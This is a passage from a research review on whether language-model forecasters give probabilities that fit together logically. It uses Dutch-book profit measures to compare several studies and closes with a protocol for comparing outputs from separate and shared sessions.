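The profit also depends on which events are on the list. In one variation, the prompt described two stocks and the researchers asked 14 questions about each. With no question connecting the stocks, the combined profit for both lists was the larger of the two separate profits. Adding 16 questions about joint outcomes, such as both stocks falling sharply, raised the combined profit by 0.00244 on average.

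A longer list can only raise the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. Each list contained the four ranges for one stock and four joint outcomes. In the "linked" lists, the joint outcomes paired one range for the first stock with each range for the second, so their prices had to add up to the price of that one range. In the "dispersed" lists, each joint outcome involved a different range, and no such sum applied. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked lists. A similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

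A low profit on a list with few logical connections is therefore weak evidence of coherence. For the same reason, we can't rank models by comparing profits from different lists, such as Andrews and Sarkar's 0.002 and the 0.151 that Dragonevskiy measured between question formats.

### Other studies of separate answers

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a similar design for questions about world events. They took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. From these they built groups of related questions, such as P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q", and put each question to the forecaster separately. They ran ten logical checks, each on 500 groups. A language model wrote and screened the groups, so a few of the apparent violations may not be real Dutch books. This is less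 likely with Andrews and Sarkar's ranges, whose logical relations are known from the start.

Their measure is the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker that uses a logarithmic rule, which makes errors near 0 and 1 more costly. If p is the price of a claim and q the price of its negation, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Prices of 0.50 for a claim and 0.60 for its negation give a profit of about 0.01 on Paleka and colleagues' logarithmic measure, the level at which they start to count a violation. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give 0.05 for each. The logarithmic measure suits someone who thinks that confusing 1% with 11% is worse than confusing 50% with 60%.

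By this standard, the reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the groups from forecasting sites, the paraphrase check on 56%, and the "and" check, which allows a range of answers, on only 24%. A paraphrase failure across separate queries is a law-of-one-price book. But Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster's answers vary from run to run, and these rates don't separate that variation from the effect of wording. The rates also come from an older model.

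They too found that coherence correlated with accuracy. On the questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.62 for all the checks combined. On the news questions, it was 0.49 for the combined checks but −0.36 for the negation check, meaning that more negation violations went with better accuracy. The combined checks predicted accuracy only a little better than error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, which had correlations with the same Brier scores of 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

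Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that generates related questions, answers them, and adjusts its answers to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. It can still fail a check it was adjusted on. If three successive paraphrases of a question get prices of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the system averages each price with the next, the first two become 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ.

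Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, estimated a model's confidence by sampling 16 answers to a question and counting how many agreed. In 31% of cases, their main model was more confident about a two-step question than about its second step alone, although getting the whole question right requires getting that step right. The model's beliefs may be incoherent or, as they point out, agreement between samples may not measure belief. Chance may also contribute. If the true rate of agreement were 80% for both questions, the two-step question would score higher about 40% of the time with 16 samples of each. The test measures confidence across a group of runs, so the result isn't any single instance's betting price.

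A related workshop paper, Matta, Naphade and Zou's *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, adds a training method that penalizes a model for the Dutch books it allows. The paper reports that this method improved coherence more than training on Brier scores did.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* cites an audit by Li and colleagues of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The probabilities it gave separately for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times the variation between repeated calls. As with GPT-OSS-120B, random variation explains little of the mismatch.

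All these studies treat stated or estimated probabilities as prices. Andrews also describes Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who observe that incoherent probabilities expose language models to Dutch books and propose correcting the models' answers afterwards. No published study seems to have had a bookie make the bets in a Dutch book with several live instances.

The closest study is probably *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), which covers 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026, each through an agent running on the same Qwen3-235B model. But these agents traded tokens in a common market and didn't quote prices to a bookie. Their users also gave them different strategies, so any two agents could disagree because of their instructions.

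### A protocol for comparing sessions

An investigator should fix the list of outcomes first, then the events, the exact wording of each question and the rest of the context, including any date. The model version, the temperature and the number of decimal places should also stay the same throughout. The investigator then collects five sets of prices for the same events:

1. Two sets at the same time, with every question in its own session.
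2. A third set a week later, again in separate sessions and with identical text.
3. Two sets in shared contexts, each from one session that receives the whole list.

The linear program gives a profit for each set, and it can also pool two sets by treating them as one list with two prices for every event. The pooled profit is never lower than the profit from either set alone, so a pool is comparable only with another pool of the same size. For example, if pooling the first and third sets gives a higher profit than pooling the first two, the week's delay may have made a difference. Without the two simultaneous sets, random variation could look like a change over time.

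Random variation also produces some profit even when the average prices are coherent, because the profit can't be negative. The investigator should therefore repeat each set several times and also calculate the profit from the averaged prices. It takes many cases to tell a small difference from chance. With Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events, one round of five sets needs 3 × 14 + 2 = 44 queries per stock-day, or 4,400 for all 100 stock-days, a little over 1% of the queries they ran.

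The table assumes that the sessions had no memory feature and that "little profit" means no more than rounding would produce.

| Result | Likely explanation | Kind of book |
|---|---|---|
| Profit within one shared context | One instance gave conflicting prices with every question in view | Synchronic, whether the bettor is the instance, the model or the system |
| Profit across separate sessions, but little within or between shared contexts | The model doesn't fit its answers together when the questions arrive separately | Interpersonal if the instance is the bettor, otherwise synchronic |
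| Little profit within each shared context, but a profit from pooling the two | Each instance is coherent, but they disagree | Interpersonal if the instance is the bettor, otherwise synchronic |
| Profit across separate sessions that disappears when repeated prices are averaged | Random sampling | Interpersonal if each quote counts as an instance's credence; otherwise a fault in the quotes |
| More profit from pooling the first and third sets than from pooling the first two | The weights, the settings or some hidden text changed during the week | Diachronic if the trades fail the reordering test and the bettor is the model or the system |
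| Little profit from any set or pool | The prices fit together on this list | None found, though a longer list might reveal one |

GPT-OSS-120B's results rule out the first row, at least for next-day stock returns, and its repeated answers make random sampling an unlikely explanation. Deciding between the second and third rows would require pooling the prices from two sessions that each received the full list.
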